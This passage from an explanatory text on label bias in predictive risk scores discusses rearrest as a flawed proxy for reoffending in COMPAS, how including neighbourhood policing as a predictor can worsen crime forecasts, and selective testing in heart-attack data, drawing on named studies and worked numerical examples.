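In 2016 ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had labelled Black people high risk more often than white people (a higher false positive rate). Among those with a new arrest, it had labelled white people low risk more often than Black people (a higher false negative rate).

Critics of the analysis, including Northpointe's researchers, replied that COMPAS met two other standards. It had predictive parity, meaning that about the same share of Black and white defendants labelled high risk were later rearrested, and it was calibrated by race. Researchers then proved that a score generally cannot have both predictive parity and equal error rates when the groups have different rearrest rates. Many people concluded that the gap in error rates was a by-product of the gap in rearrest rates.

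Both sides had used rearrest to measure reoffending. Fogliato and colleagues asked what would happen to both sides' conclusions if some people without a new arrest had reoffended. They call these people "hidden recidivists".

Their error model is the one from the first section with a set to zero:

P(Y = 1 | x) = (1 − b(x)) · P(Y* = 1 | x).

The missed share, b(x), can vary with anything about the person. To simplify the presentation, they also assume that police arrest every Black reoffender. They acknowledge that this is implausible, suggest reading the error as the extra share of hidden reoffenders among white defendants, and drop the assumption in a supplement.

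They fix a single number, h, the share of all white defendants who are hidden reoffenders, instead of estimating b(x). They then work out the best and worst results that any arrangement of those people could produce. This is a sensitivity analysis, which recomputes a conclusion over a range of assumptions that cannot be checked against the data.

Suppose police rearrest 40 of 100 white defendants, and COMPAS had labelled 21 of those 40 high risk and 19 low risk. Of the 60 people not rearrested, it had labelled 14 high risk and 46 low risk. These counts give a false positive rate of 23% and a false negative rate of 48%, matching the rates for white defendants in the COMPAS data.

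Suppose that 12 of the 60 did reoffend. Fogliato and colleagues use an h of 12% because it raises the reoffending rate among white defendants to the rearrest rate among Black defendants. The effect depends on which labels the 12 had received.

| Hidden reoffenders | False positive rate | False negative rate | Share of high-risk group who reoffend |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 48% | 60% |
| 12, all labelled low risk | 29% | 60% | 60% |
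| 12, all labelled high risk | 4% | 37% | 94% |
| 12, labelled like those arrested | 16% | 48% | 78% |

The second and third rows are the bounds. In general, if N is the share of defendants without a new arrest and F is the share who have no new arrest but a high-risk label, then

(F − h)/(N − h) ≤ true false positive rate ≤ F/(N − h).

The bounds for the other two columns come from the same kind of counting.

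This result weakens the argument that different rearrest rates explain the gap in error rates. When h is 12%, Black and white defendants reoffend at the same rate, but Fogliato and colleagues found that most arrangements of the hidden reoffenders produced larger racial disparities than ProPublica reported. Predictive parity may also fail. Hidden reoffenders can only raise the share in the last column, and if they resemble the people police arrested, it rises from 60% to 78% for white defendants and stays the same for Black defendants. A high-risk label would then indicate a lower chance of reoffending for Black defendants than for white defendants.

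### How little error changes the verdict

For calibration, the researchers looked for the smallest h that would overturn the finding that COMPAS treats the races alike. At 4%, some arrangements of hidden reoffenders made the score fail a standard statistical test. At 7%, it could fail under every arrangement. If police rearrest 40% of white defendants, an h of 7% means they miss 7 of every 47 white reoffenders, or about 15%, while catching all Black reoffenders.

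A second test compares the races separately at each of the ten COMPAS score levels. It found no sign of miscalibration in the recorded data (p = 0.49), but 20 hidden reoffenders were enough to reverse that result if all of them had a score of 8, where the gap between the races was already widest. When the researchers limited the hidden reoffenders at each level to a tenth of the number rearrested, reversing the result took 30.

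The figures of 20 and 30 come from a search for the most damaging arrangement of hidden reoffenders, so they show how little the data rule out and are not estimates of real error. Failing a statistical test also means only that a gap is detectable, and in a large dataset even a small gap can be. The 7% result is more informative because it does not depend on where the hidden reoffenders are.

Error in the label can also make a fair score look unfair. Fogliato and colleagues built a score from Pennsylvania sentencing records that overestimated white offenders' risk of rearrest. Police rearrested 13,552 white offenders. If another 1,001 had reoffended without being arrested, the score could have been calibrated for reoffending. Those 1,001 would be 6.9% of all white reoffenders. Lowering white offenders' scores to match their rearrest rate might therefore have introduced a bias.

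The method's bounds quickly become too wide to be useful as h increases. COMPAS has an AUC of about 0.69 for white defendants when the outcome is rearrest. For reoffending, the AUC could be from 0.63 to 0.76 if h is 5%, and from 0.51 (hardly better than guessing) to 0.84 if h is 12%.

Stronger assumptions narrow the bounds. In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) repeated the analysis assuming that police are equally likely to miss any reoffender of a given race. The false negative rate is then known exactly and stays at 48%, as the last row of the table shows. They also tried the opposite error model, in which every reoffender has a record but some records are false. This gave different bounds, but they consider the model less realistic for COMPAS. They advise starting with as few assumptions as possible and adding others one at a time, because an unrealistic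 assumption can produce narrow bounds and false confidence.

### Arrest rates for violent crimes

A sensitivity analysis needs outside evidence of how large the error is. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) compares violent crimes in police records with the arrests that followed. It covers about 3.5 million incidents from 16 states between 2007 and 2016, each with one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or white. The table shows the percentage of incidents that led to an arrest.

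| Offence | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 73% | 67% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |

For these crimes, police were more likely to arrest white offenders than Black offenders, the reverse of the pattern for drugs. Much of the difference comes from where the crimes happened. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54% in and around Nashville, and within each area the rates for Black and white offenders were similar. But 51% of Tennessee's simple assaults by Black offenders happened in Memphis, compared with 5% of those by white offenders, so the statewide arrest rate was 20 percentage points higher for white offenders.

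The researchers suggest two reasons why arrest rates are lower where more of the offenders are Black. Police may put less effort into crimes against Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. Arrest laws and record-keeping also differ from place to place. The data cannot separate these explanations. The researchers also could not settle on one estimate of the effect of race after allowing for the circumstances of the crime, because its size and sometimes its direction changed depending on which incidents they included.

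Differences in arrest rates between places and between crimes affect a risk score even if race plays no part. Suppose two people, one in Nashville and one in Memphis, each have a 20% chance of committing one simple assault. At the recorded arrest rates, the chance of being arrested for it is about 11% in Nashville and 5% in Memphis. A model trained on rearrests from both cities would underestimate reoffending in Memphis. It would also underestimate the risk from people who commit rape, since police make an arrest in only about a quarter of recorded cases.

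These arrest rates are probably too high because police records leave out unreported crimes. The records may also leave out complaints that police dismissed as unfounded, and they count a wrongful arrest as a solved crime. They list most Hispanic people as white, and the 16 states do not represent the whole country.

### Adding unreported crimes

Fogliato, Kuchibhotla and colleagues (2023) partly accounted for crimes missing from police records in *Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records*. They used the National Crime Victimization Survey, in which a representative sample of households report crimes against them and whether the police found out. From 11,145 incidents, they estimated how the chance of police finding out depends on factors such as the type of crime, the victim's injuries and whether the victim knew the offender. They then weighted each crime in the police records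 by one divided by that chance. For example, if police learn of a quarter of the assaults of a certain kind, each recorded assault of that kind counts as four.

By one estimate, police learn of about one in two violent offences and make an arrest for one in five. Police were slightly more likely to learn of crimes by Black offenders but less likely to make an arrest for them. Most racial differences were small after accounting for the circumstances of the crime, although arrest for robbery still appeared more likely when the offender was white.

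The method assumes that a given kind of crime is as likely to reach the police in those states as nationally. It also relies on victims to describe the offender, so it cannot cover drug offences or most thefts.

The arrest rate per crime also differs from the chance that a person who reoffends is arrested at least once, which is the quantity needed for a risk score. If each crime carried an independent 20% chance of arrest, someone who committed one crime would have a 20% chance of at least one arrest, compared with 67% for five crimes and 89% for ten. So b may be much lower for frequent offenders than the one-in-five figure suggests. The police data do not identify offenders across incidents, so nobody can calculate b from them. Fogliato and colleagues (2021) cite evidence that a small group of people who commit more than 100 crimes a year have a low chance of arrest for each one.

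### Simulated offences in Harris County

In *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) studied all the main types of crime, including drug offences and drunk driving. They took 10,000 people from the court records of Harris County, Texas, which cover 1992 to 2012 and identify individuals. For each person they calculated four scores in current use: the PSA's scores for any new arrest and for a new violent arrest, a pretrial score from Virginia (VPRAI) and a British reconviction score (OGRS3).

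The researchers compared Black and white people of the same sex and similar age who had similar numbers of arrests for each type of crime. They then estimated how many offences went unobserved. If a group has 100 arrests for some crime and surveys suggest that 10% of such crimes lead to arrest, the group committed about 1,000 of them. Arrest rates for drugs and drunk driving came from a national survey in which people report their own behaviour, and the rest came from the victimization survey. The researchers used a computer to assign the unobserved offences at random within each group, giving more to people with more arrests for that crime. Finally, they compared people with similar total numbers of offences.

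The table shows how much higher Black people's scores were on average, as a percentage of each score's range.

| Score | Similar arrests | Similar estimated offences |
|---|---|---|
| PSA, any new arrest | 1.1 | 7.1 |
| PSA, new violent arrest | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| OGRS3 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| VPRAI | 2.8 | 10.7 |

The gap grows because the scores count previous arrests. Suppose police make an arrest for 10% of one group's offences and 5% of another's. If one person from each group has committed 20 offences, the first will have two arrests on average and the second will have one, so the first will get a higher score. Matching people on arrests hides this difference, because it pairs a person from the first group with someone from the second who has committed, on average, twice as many offences.

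The results for Black and white people changed little when the researchers varied how they assigned the unobserved offences. The results for Hispanic people were unstable, partly because the victimization survey had too few cases to estimate separate arrest rates for them. A bigger worry is that the researchers applied national average arrest rates to one county, even though the Tennessee figures show how much two cities in the same state can differ. The surveys also depend on honest answers and miss people in prison.

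The study measures error in the predictors more directly than error in the label. It shows that people with similar estimated past offending get different scores, but not how often they go on to reoffend. If past offending predicts future offending equally well for Black and white defendants, the scores overstate Black defendants' risk relative to white defendants', but the study did not test that assumption. The amount of bias also depends on the mix of crimes. Zilka and colleagues think that arrests for drugs and drunk driving are a likely cause of the bias in the PSA's score for any new arrest.

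### Whether arrests for violent crime are good enough

Some criminologists accept that arrests in general are a biased measure of offending but defend using arrests for violent crime. Beck and Blumstein concluded in 2018 that these could be an almost racially unbiased measure. Supporters make three main arguments. The racial mix of violent offenders whom victims describe in surveys roughly matches the mix of people arrested. Studies of police records find that Black violent offenders are no more likely to be arrested than white ones. And officers have less freedom to overlook a violent crime than a minor one.

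Later research by Fogliato and colleagues largely supports the second argument. But they object in their 2021 paper that similar averages for two races do not mean that every offender is equally likely to be arrested, and the differences between cities and types of crime are large. Both sides can be right. Violent arrests may be adequate for checking whether a score favours one race on average across many places, but they are much weaker evidence that one defendant is more dangerous than another if the two live in different cities or tend to commit different crimes. Violent rearrests are also fairly rare, so developers have less data to train a model.

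None of this evidence supports measuring reoffending by arrests of every kind, which COMPAS predicts. *Risk, Race, & Recidivism*, a 2016 study by Skeem and Lowenkamp, tested a federal risk score against future arrests. It attributed 66% of the racial difference in scores to criminal history, which Skeem and Lowenkamp did not regard as a proxy for race. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that criminal history depends partly on who gets arrested.

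Cofone and Khern-am-nuai hold that arrest is a flawed measure even for violent crime, and that COMPAS is unbiased as a measure of rearrest but biased as a measure of reoffending. They argue that fairness adjustments reduce a score's accuracy at predicting rearrest, and that an adjustment that offsets bias in arrests could make the score better at predicting crime. This is their reply to opponents of such adjustments, who often say that they make scores less accurate and so put the public at risk.

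That is a sound objection to using rearrest to measure the cost of fairness, but their evidence does not show that a particular adjustment would help. They compared Black defendants in the COMPAS data with otherwise similar people and found recorded recidivism 12 to 19 percentage points higher among the Black defendants. They interpret this gap as bias, probably from policing, though they acknowledge that their evidence for that source is inconclusive. A difference in offending, or in circumstances the data leave out, could produce the same gap, so the gap alone does not identify its cause.

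An adjustment helps only if it moves scores in the right direction by about the right amount. Groups A and B in the example already have the same average score, 30%, so requiring equal averages would not change the error. In places where police arrest Black offenders less often than white ones for violent crimes, lowering Black defendants' scores could make predictions of violent reoffending worse.

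Using convictions as the label instead of arrests should exclude some false arrests, because courts examine the evidence. But a conviction normally requires an arrest first, so this label misses the crimes that arrests miss, as well as those whose cases prosecutors drop. *Sonoma SB 36 County PSA Validation January 2023 revision* (2023) checks the PSA against new arrests, court filings, convictions and violent arrests. Good results on all four would be weak evidence about reoffending because the four records miss most of the same crimes.

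*Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, places more confidence in studies of outcomes that depend less on police resources, such as failure to appear in court. Courts know whether a defendant came to a hearing, so their records of attendance should contain little error. But failure to appear is a different outcome from reoffending, since a person who poses no danger can miss a hearing because of illness or a missed bus.

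## Neighbourhood policing and predictors that make a risk score worse

A developer who has no better label than rearrest can still choose which predictors to use. The usual advice is to include all of them, the "kitchen sink" approach, because a model with plenty of data will give useless predictors almost no weight and will gain from useful ones. In *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2024), Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel showed that this reasoning is sound for the proxy outcome but can fail for the target. For example, adding where a person lives can improve a model's forecasts of arrests while making its forecasts of crime worse.

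### Two people with the same record

Suppose police arrested two people three times each last year. The first lives where 30% of offences lead to an arrest, and the second where 10% do. The first person therefore committed about 10 offences and the second about 30. Extreme behaviour tends to become less extreme, so suppose that next year each person's number of offences moves halfway towards the average of 20. The first will commit 15 offences and the second 25. At the same arrest rates, the first can expect 4.5 arrests and the second 2.5.

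A model of arrests that uses past arrests and neighbourhood will correctly predict more arrests for the first person. If a judge reads its score as a forecast of crime, the judge will rank the two people in the wrong order. A model that uses only past arrests gives them the same score, which is also wrong, but less so.

The example assumes that offending changes from year to year. If both people repeated last year's behaviour exactly, each would have three arrests again, and neighbourhood would add nothing to the forecast. The example also assumes that living in a heavily policed area is not itself associated with more offending. If it is, leaving neighbourhood out discards some real information about crime.

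Past arrests are a collider, meaning a variable with two causes, here offending and policing. Among people with the same number of arrests, those who live under heavier policing must have offended less on average. Offending and policing are therefore negatively related within that group, even if they are unrelated in the whole population.

### When a predictor does harm

Let X be the predictors already in the model and Z the one under consideration. With enough data, the smaller model learns p = E[Y | X] and the larger one learns q = E[Y | X, Z]. Theorem 1 gives the change in squared error for the target when a developer adds Z:

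E[(q − Y*)²] − E[(p − Y*)²] = G − 2 · E[Cov(q, Y* | X)],

where G = E[Var(Y | X)] − E[Var(Y | X, Z)].

G is the amount by which Z reduces the error in forecasting the proxy, and it is never negative. It counts against Z in this formula because the larger model's predictions vary more. The extra variation helps to the extent that, among people with the same X, the larger model gives higher predictions to those with a higher Y*, which the last term measures. When the proxy is perfect, the covariance equals G, the right-hand side becomes −G, and the kitchen-sink advice holds. The advice also holds if the error in the proxy is random noise unrelated to any of the predictors.

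Corollary 1 is a simpler rule for a single predictor, Z, that enters the larger model as a linear term, q = f(X) + cZ. Leaving Z out gives better forecasts of the target if, among people with the same X, Z is correlated with the proxy and the target in opposite directions or is uncorrelated with the target.

Opposite signs are enough to condemn a predictor, but a predictor can do harm without them. Under the same straight-line condition, the theorem's right-hand side simplifies to

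c · (E[Cov(Y, Z | X)] − 2 · E[Cov(Y*, Z | X)]).

If Z is positively related to the proxy, then c is positive, and including Z makes the risk score worse whenever Z's covariance with the target is less than half its covariance with the proxy. Developers can calculate the covariance with the proxy from their data, but they need outside knowledge or an assumption for the covariance with the target.

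### The arithmetic of a simulated arrest model

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrate the result with an artificial population. Z is the level of policing in a person's neighbourhood, B is past criminal behaviour and A is past arrests. Future behaviour is the target, Y*, and future arrests are the proxy, Y. Every variable has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and

A = αZ + γB + noise,

Y = αZ + γY* + noise.

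Policing affects arrests by α, and behaviour affects them by γ. The link between neighbourhood and behaviour is β, and δ is how far behaviour persists for reasons other than neighbourhood. In this example, α, γ and δ are 0.4 and β is 0, so people in heavily policed areas offend no more than anyone else.

Multiplying the coefficients along each path between two variables, then adding the products, gives their correlation. Policing has a correlation of 0.4 with past arrests, 0.4 with future arrests and 0 with future behaviour. Past arrests have a correlation of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 with future behaviour. Past and future arrests are connected through both policing and behaviour, so their correlation is 0.4² + 0.4² × 0.4 = 0.224.

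A model that predicts future arrests from past arrests alone therefore predicts 0.224A. As a forecast of behaviour, its mean squared error is

1 + 0.224² − 2 × 0.224 × 0.16 ≈ 0.978.

That is a little better than predicting the average for everybody, which has an error of 1.

With policing added, the regression weights are

past arrests: (0.224 − 0.4 × 0.4) / (1 − 0.4²) = 0.064/0.84 ≈ 0.076,

policing: (0.4 − 0.224 × 0.4) / (1 − 0.4²) = 0.3104/0.84 ≈ 0.370.

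These predictions have a variance of 0.076² + 0.370² + 2 × 0.4 × 0.076 × 0.370, or about 0.165. Their covariance with future behaviour is only 0.076 × 0.16, or about 0.012, because policing contributes nothing to it. The mean squared error is

1 + 0.1649 − 2 × 0.0122 ≈ 1.140.

The larger model is worse than guessing the average. A developer who tested both models on arrests would instead find the larger one more accurate, because its error in forecasting arrests is 0.835, compared with 0.950 for the smaller model.

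Among people with the same past arrests, policing has a positive covariance with future arrests (0.4 − 0.224 × 0.4 = 0.310) and a negative covariance with future behaviour (0 − 0.16 × 0.4 = −0.064), as the corollary requires.

The error increases partly because the larger model's predictions are more spread out. The larger model also ranks people less accurately. The correlation between prediction and future behaviour drops from 0.16 to 0.03, so a judge who released the people with the lowest scores would be choosing almost at random.

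All of this assumes that β is 0. The table shows the mean squared error in forecasting behaviour for three values of β, with the other three numbers kept at 0.4. The last column gives the lowest error any model could reach with these two predictors.

| Link between neighbourhood and behaviour (β) | Trained on arrests, without policing | Trained on arrests, with policing | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
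| 0 | 0.978 | 1.140 | 0.970 |
| 0.2 | 0.936 | 1.017 | 0.927 |
| 0.4 | 0.853 | 0.842 | 0.803 |

At a β of 0.2, people in heavily policed areas offend more, even compared with others who have the same record, yet including policing as a predictor still makes the forecast worse. Policing's coefficients for the proxy and for actual offending have opposite signs only when β is below about 0.09, but the model without policing forecasts better until β reaches about 0.38. So a developer who dropped predictors only when the signs differed would keep some that make the forecast worse.

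### Felony cases and health costs

To add some realism, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used records of 25,918 felony arrests of Black and white people in a large American county between 2013 and 2019. They trained two models on actual rearrests. One used age and the number of past arrests, and the other also used whether the arrest took place in a police district with disproportionately many arrests.

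Nobody knows which of these people went on to offend, so the researchers simulated it. They assumed that

log odds of offending = −1 − age/100 + (past arrests)/2 + ρZ,

where Z is 1 for a heavily policed district and 0 elsewhere. They chose the first three terms to resemble a regression of actual rearrests on age and past arrests, and then varied ρ from −2 to 2. For a 30-year-old with two past arrests, the chance of offending is 43% outside the heavily policed districts. Inside them it is 21% if ρ is −1 and 67% if ρ is 1.

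Leaving location out of the model raised the AUC when ρ was negative and lowered it when ρ was large enough. This confirms that the theorem's pattern also appears for a yes/no outcome and for ranking, which the mathematics did not cover. But it is not evidence about real crime, because the researchers chose the values of ρ themselves, and nobody can tell from the records whether ρ is negative in that county.

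There is some evidence that enforcement varies between neighbourhoods for the same behaviour. *Measuring racial and ethnic disparities in traffic enforcement with large-scale telematics data* (Cai, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) used second-by-second driving speeds for hundreds of thousands of people in ten large American cities. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues report that, in this study, the number of speeding tickets differed between neighbourhoods even after allowing for how much people there sped. This supports a positive α, at least for speeding, but doesn't settle β for burglary or assault, because phones don't record those offences.

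In health care, last year's costs are analogous to neighbourhood, because access to care affects both last year's costs and next year's. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used the synthetic data based on the hospital in the cost study to train two models to predict future cost. One model had 150 predictors covering demographics, past costs and current health, and the other had 128, all about current health. They then counted how many of the patients each model ranked highest had at least three chronic conditions the following year.

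The smaller model found more of these patients and selected more Black patients at every programme size the researchers tried, up to about 20,000 places, even though it was still trained to predict cost. This is useful for a health plan that has only billing data for training.

The comparison probably makes the smaller model look somewhat better than it is, because that model kept diagnoses as predictors and the test also counted diagnosed conditions. The researchers also removed 22 predictors at once, reasoning that past spending and demographics are not direct measures of health. The result therefore doesn't show which of the 22 made the larger model worse, and some, such as age, might have improved it.

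### Letting experts choose the predictors

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, point out that the theorem gives no method for choosing which predictors to drop. They propose starting with no predictors and adding only those that experts consider relevant. Goel worked on both papers.

They tried this on 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20, and the researchers treated these scores as the truth. They then made a biased proxy by raising men's scores and lowering women's, by up to 2.5 points each on average. One model used text embeddings, long lists of numbers that a language model computes to represent a document. Another used 396 features the researchers drew up with the admissions officers, such as grades in particular courses and the strength of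 a recommendation. A third model, the kitchen-sink model, used both.

The kitchen-sink model predicted the biased scores better than the model with expert features, but it predicted the original scores worse. The embeddings revealed an applicant's gender almost perfectly, with an AUC of 99.6%, so a model could learn to mark women down. Removing names, pronouns and similar clues only lowered the AUC to 81.3%, compared with 61.7% for the expert features. At the largest bias, a programme that admitted the top fifth of applicants as ranked by the embeddings model would have taken almost no women.

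This fits the results of Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*. In seven datasets, they changed favourable labels to unfavourable ones for a disadvantaged group and varied how well the other predictors identified its members. Wrong labels combined with predictors that identified members well could do far more harm than having few members of the group in the training data.

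Admissions was an easy test of the expert features, though, because the researchers had revised the list wherever early models disagreed with the officers, and then used the same officers' scores as the truth. The list also gives little protection against bias tied to a feature on it. When Isley and colleagues made the proxy favour applicants who had studied economics, business or engineering, the quality of the admitted class fell as the bias grew, because the applicant's subject was one of the features.

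### Keeping the predictor and modelling the arrests

Mikhaeil and colleagues, whose diabetes model appeared earlier, accept the theorem but object to the remedy. They argue that if the analyst knows enough about how arrests arise, it is better to keep neighbourhood in the model and correct for its effect on arrests.

Their argument starts from linear regression. Let w be the weights that a regression on the target outcome would give to the predictors x. Define the error as proxy minus target, e = Y − Y*. (The paper states it the other way round, but its formulas need this sign.) Now split the error into a part that varies with the predictors, a part that varies with the target, and a remainder r unrelated to either:

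e = u · x + gY* + r.

Since Y = Y* + e, a regression on the proxy gives the predictors the weights

(1 + g)w + u.

This is the first proposition. The weights are right if u and g are both zero, as they are when the error is random. Otherwise the weights differ from w by k = gw + u. The second proposition is that the prediction errors are then correlated with the predictors, so the predictions are systematically too high for some kinds of people and too low for others. The third gives a minimum increase in the mean squared error, which is k² for a single predictor with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

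The simulated arrests show how this works. With β at 0, subtracting Y* from the equation for future arrests gives

e = 0.4Z − 0.6Y* + noise,

so g is −0.6, and u is 0.4 for policing and 0 for past arrests. A regression on behaviour itself would give past arrests a weight of 0.190 and policing a weight of −0.076. By the formula, a regression on arrests gives

past arrests: 0.4 × 0.190 ≈ 0.076,

policing: 0.4 × (−0.076) + 0.4 ≈ 0.370,

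the same weights as before. The weight on policing should be slightly negative, and the proxy makes it strongly positive. As a result, the model overestimates offending by 0.4 standard deviations for every standard deviation of extra policing. Leaving policing out reduces this bias to 0.09 but does not remove it, because past arrests also reflect policing.

We can also write the correct forecast as 0.190 × (A − 0.4Z). This formula subtracts the arrests that heavier policing would explain from a person's record and predicts from what is left. Someone from a heavily policed area therefore gets a lower score than someone with the same record from elsewhere.

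Mikhaeil and colleagues build a measurement model that makes this correction. They call it a leakage model, because some crime "leaks" away without leading to an arrest. In the notation used here, it is

A ~ normal(αZ + γB, σ),

Y ~ normal(αZ + γY*, σ),

B ~ normal(βZ, τ),

Y* ~ normal(βZ + η(B − βZ), τ√(1 − η²)).

The first number in each bracket is an average and the second is a standard deviation. The first two lines describe how policing and behaviour produce arrests. The last two describe how behaviour depends on neighbourhood and persists over time, where η is the strength of persistence. The model assumes that an arrest does not change what a person does later. If arrests deter people from crime, or push them towards it by making them lose their jobs, the analyst has to add that effect to the model.

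The model is Bayesian, so the analyst gives each unknown number a prior, or range of plausible values, and the computer narrows these ranges using the data. Vague priors were enough for α, η and σ, but the researchers centred the priors for β and γ on the true values, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and took τ as known.

With that help, the leakage model had a lower error than both regressions at every value of β tested, and came close to a model trained on actual behaviour. Its errors were also unrelated to policing. Removing neighbourhood from the leakage model slightly reduced its accuracy and brought the bias back.

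The simulated population followed the model's equations exactly, and the priors were set using the simulation's true parameter values. The result therefore shows how much a correct measurement model can help. The gain in the table is small when β is 0 (0.970 against 0.978) and larger when β is 0.4 (0.803 against 0.853).

### How much each remedy requires the analyst to know

β cannot be estimated from arrest data, which show only the total effect of policing on arrests, α + βγ. In the example this total is 0.4, which could arise because police arrest more readily (α = 0.4, β = 0) or partly because people offend more (α = 0.24, β = 0.4), with γ = 0.4 in both cases. Mikhaeil and colleagues tried wrong values of β and γ and found that getting β right mattered most for avoiding bias between neighbourhoods.

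If γ is right but the assumed β is wrong, the leakage model's mean squared error rises by the square of the mistake. In the example, when the true β is 0, an analyst who assumes 0.1 gets an error of 0.980, slightly worse than leaving policing out. One who assumes 0.2 gets 1.010, worse than guessing the average. A mistake about γ can have a smaller effect, as assuming 0.3 instead of 0.4 raises the error only from 0.970 to 0.973.

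Leaving policing out of the model requires much weaker assumptions. With the other numbers at 0.4, the analyst only has to believe that β is below about 0.38 and does not need a more exact value. That judgment may be defensible when no good estimate exists and the predictor's link to the target is probably weak, as with the police district of an arrest. The leakage model is the better choice when outside research gives a good estimate of the size of the link, as national blood tests did for insurance and missed diabetes. An expert list requires people who can say which predictors ought to matter, and a label whose bias comes mainly through predictors they would leave out.

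If a developer can observe the target outcome for even a small sample, many of these assumptions become unnecessary. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest using such a sample to check which predictors help, even if it is too small to train a model on. No such sample exists for crime, and Mikhaeil and colleagues concede that the relationship between crime and policing is virtually impossible to quantify. They recommend a sensitivity analysis in that case.

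Suppose two defendants both have a record one standard deviation above average, but one comes from an area with average policing and the other from an area where policing is one standard deviation above average. The leakage model predicts 0.19 for the first, whatever value of β the analyst assumes. For the second, it predicts 0.11 if β is 0 and 0.31 if β is 0.2. The second defendant looks more dangerous than the first only if β is above about 0.08.

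## Heart attacks and knee pain recorded through doctors' judgments

Patients and doctors influence which illnesses are recorded, much as the police influence which crimes are. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017) warned in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* that health data measure both the outcome and the predictors imperfectly, so a model can reproduce and even magnify doctors' mistakes. One of their examples is a model that predicts strokes from hospital records. Its strongest predictors were an earlier stroke and a history of cardiovascular disease, as any doctor would expect, but also an accidental injury, a benign breast lump, a colonoscopy and sinusitis.

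An injury could have a medical link to stroke, for instance if a small stroke that nobody noticed caused a fall. It is hard to think of one for sinusitis or a breast lump. But people who have these conditions on file are people who go to the doctor, and a stroke gets on file in the same way. Someone whose arm suddenly goes numb has to seek care, a doctor has to suspect a stroke and order a scan, and somebody has to enter the code. Leaving false records aside,

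P(recorded stroke | x) = P(stroke | x) × P(seeks care) × P(doctor tests) × P(coded),

where each of the last three terms is the chance of that step for a person with characteristics x who has had a stroke and got through the steps before it.

Suppose two people each have a 2% chance of a stroke. For the first, who sees doctors often, the three chances are 90%, 90% and 95%. For the second, who puts off appointments, they are 60%, 75% and 90%. The model would predict a risk of 1.5% for the first and 0.8% for the second. If a hospital used these scores to decide whom to scan, it would find more strokes in people like the first, and the next model would give them even higher scores.

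### Test results for 3% of patients

The same problem is worse for heart attacks. Obermeyer (2023), in the slides *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, calls the meaning of "acute coronary syndrome" (a new blockage in the arteries that supply the heart) "a data question", because a developer has to choose a variable to predict. One candidate is troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood, but kidney failure can raise it too. Another is ST elevation, a pattern on the electrocardiogram (ECG), but many patients with a blockage don't have it.

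The definitive test is cardiac catheterisation. A cardiologist threads an instrument into the arteries, injects dye and looks for a blockage on an X-ray. The procedure costs about $28,000 and carries a small risk of stroke and kidney failure. Doctors can first try a stress test, which monitors the heart during exercise, but a patient with a positive result still needs catheterisation.

In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) examined 246,265 emergency visits to a leading American hospital. Doctors ordered one of the two tests after 2.9% of visits, so the other 97% have no test result. Of the patients tested, 14.6% then had a stent or bypass surgery, which the researchers counted as a positive result.

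This is another case of selective labels, like the missing ratings of applicants whom a firm never hired. Medical statisticians call it verification bias when only some patients get the test that would verify their diagnosis. Suppose 100 patients with a blockage have an ECG, and it is abnormal for 60 of them, so it detects 60% of blockages. If doctors catheterise nine in ten patients with an abnormal ECG and one in ten with a normal one, they will confirm 54 blockages in the first group and 4 in the second. A researcher who knew only about those 58 would conclude that the ECG detects 93% of blockages.

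The mistake in this example is easy to correct because doctors chose whom to test by the ECG alone. Dividing each count by its testing rate gives the true numbers, 54/0.9 = 60 and 4/0.1 = 40. In a real emergency department, doctors also notice whether a patient is sweating, grey in the face or playing down the pain, and much of that is never recorded in the database.

### Tests that found little

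Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained a model to predict test results from 16,405 facts about each patient available on arrival. They then sorted the tested patients in a held-out sample into fifths by predicted risk. The table also shows the share of all patients in each range of risk whom doctors tested, and the cost of the tests per year of life saved.

| Predicted risk | Patients tested | Positive tests | Cost per life-year |
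|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 1.2% | 1.1% | $1,352,466 |
| Second | 1.7% | 3.6% | $318,603 |
| Third | 4.7% | 7.0% | $192,482 |
| Fourth | 8.8% | 16.8% | $114,146 |
| Highest fifth | 38.3% | 42.9% | $46,017 |

The tests cost an average of $89,714 per life-year, which looks like good value by American standards. But 62% of them cost more than $150,000 per life-year, a common limit, and the model could have identified these tests beforehand. Selective labels don't affect this finding because it concerns only patients whose test results are known.

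The last row suggests that doctors also make the opposite mistake, because they left more than 60% of the riskiest patients untested. Whether that was wrong depends on what the tests would have shown. If the model's predictions held for untested patients, testing those at high risk in the held-out sample would have produced 2,738 positive results, about ten times the 266 that doctors found. Mullainathan and Obermeyer consider that number implausible.

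The researchers could show part of the reason because some patients had ECGs that the main model did not use. Among tested patients with the same predicted risk, those with ST elevation were 25 percentage points more likely to have a positive result, and doctors were also more likely to test patients with that pattern. Adding the ECG to the model lowered predicted risk for 97.5% of patients and for all of the riskiest untested patients. These doctors clearly had information that the model lacked, whereas the doctors who reviewed the cost-based scores had added very little.

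### What happened to the patients nobody tested

The researchers could not trust the predictions for untested patients, so they looked at what happened to those patients afterwards. Obermeyer calls this "detective work" in *Where machine learning fits into health and economics*. The researchers counted adverse events in the 30 days after the visit: a heart attack diagnosis backed by a troponin test, a cardiac arrest or dangerous heart rhythm, or death from any cause. Guidelines for emergency doctors recommend considering a test when the risk of such an event exceeds 2%.

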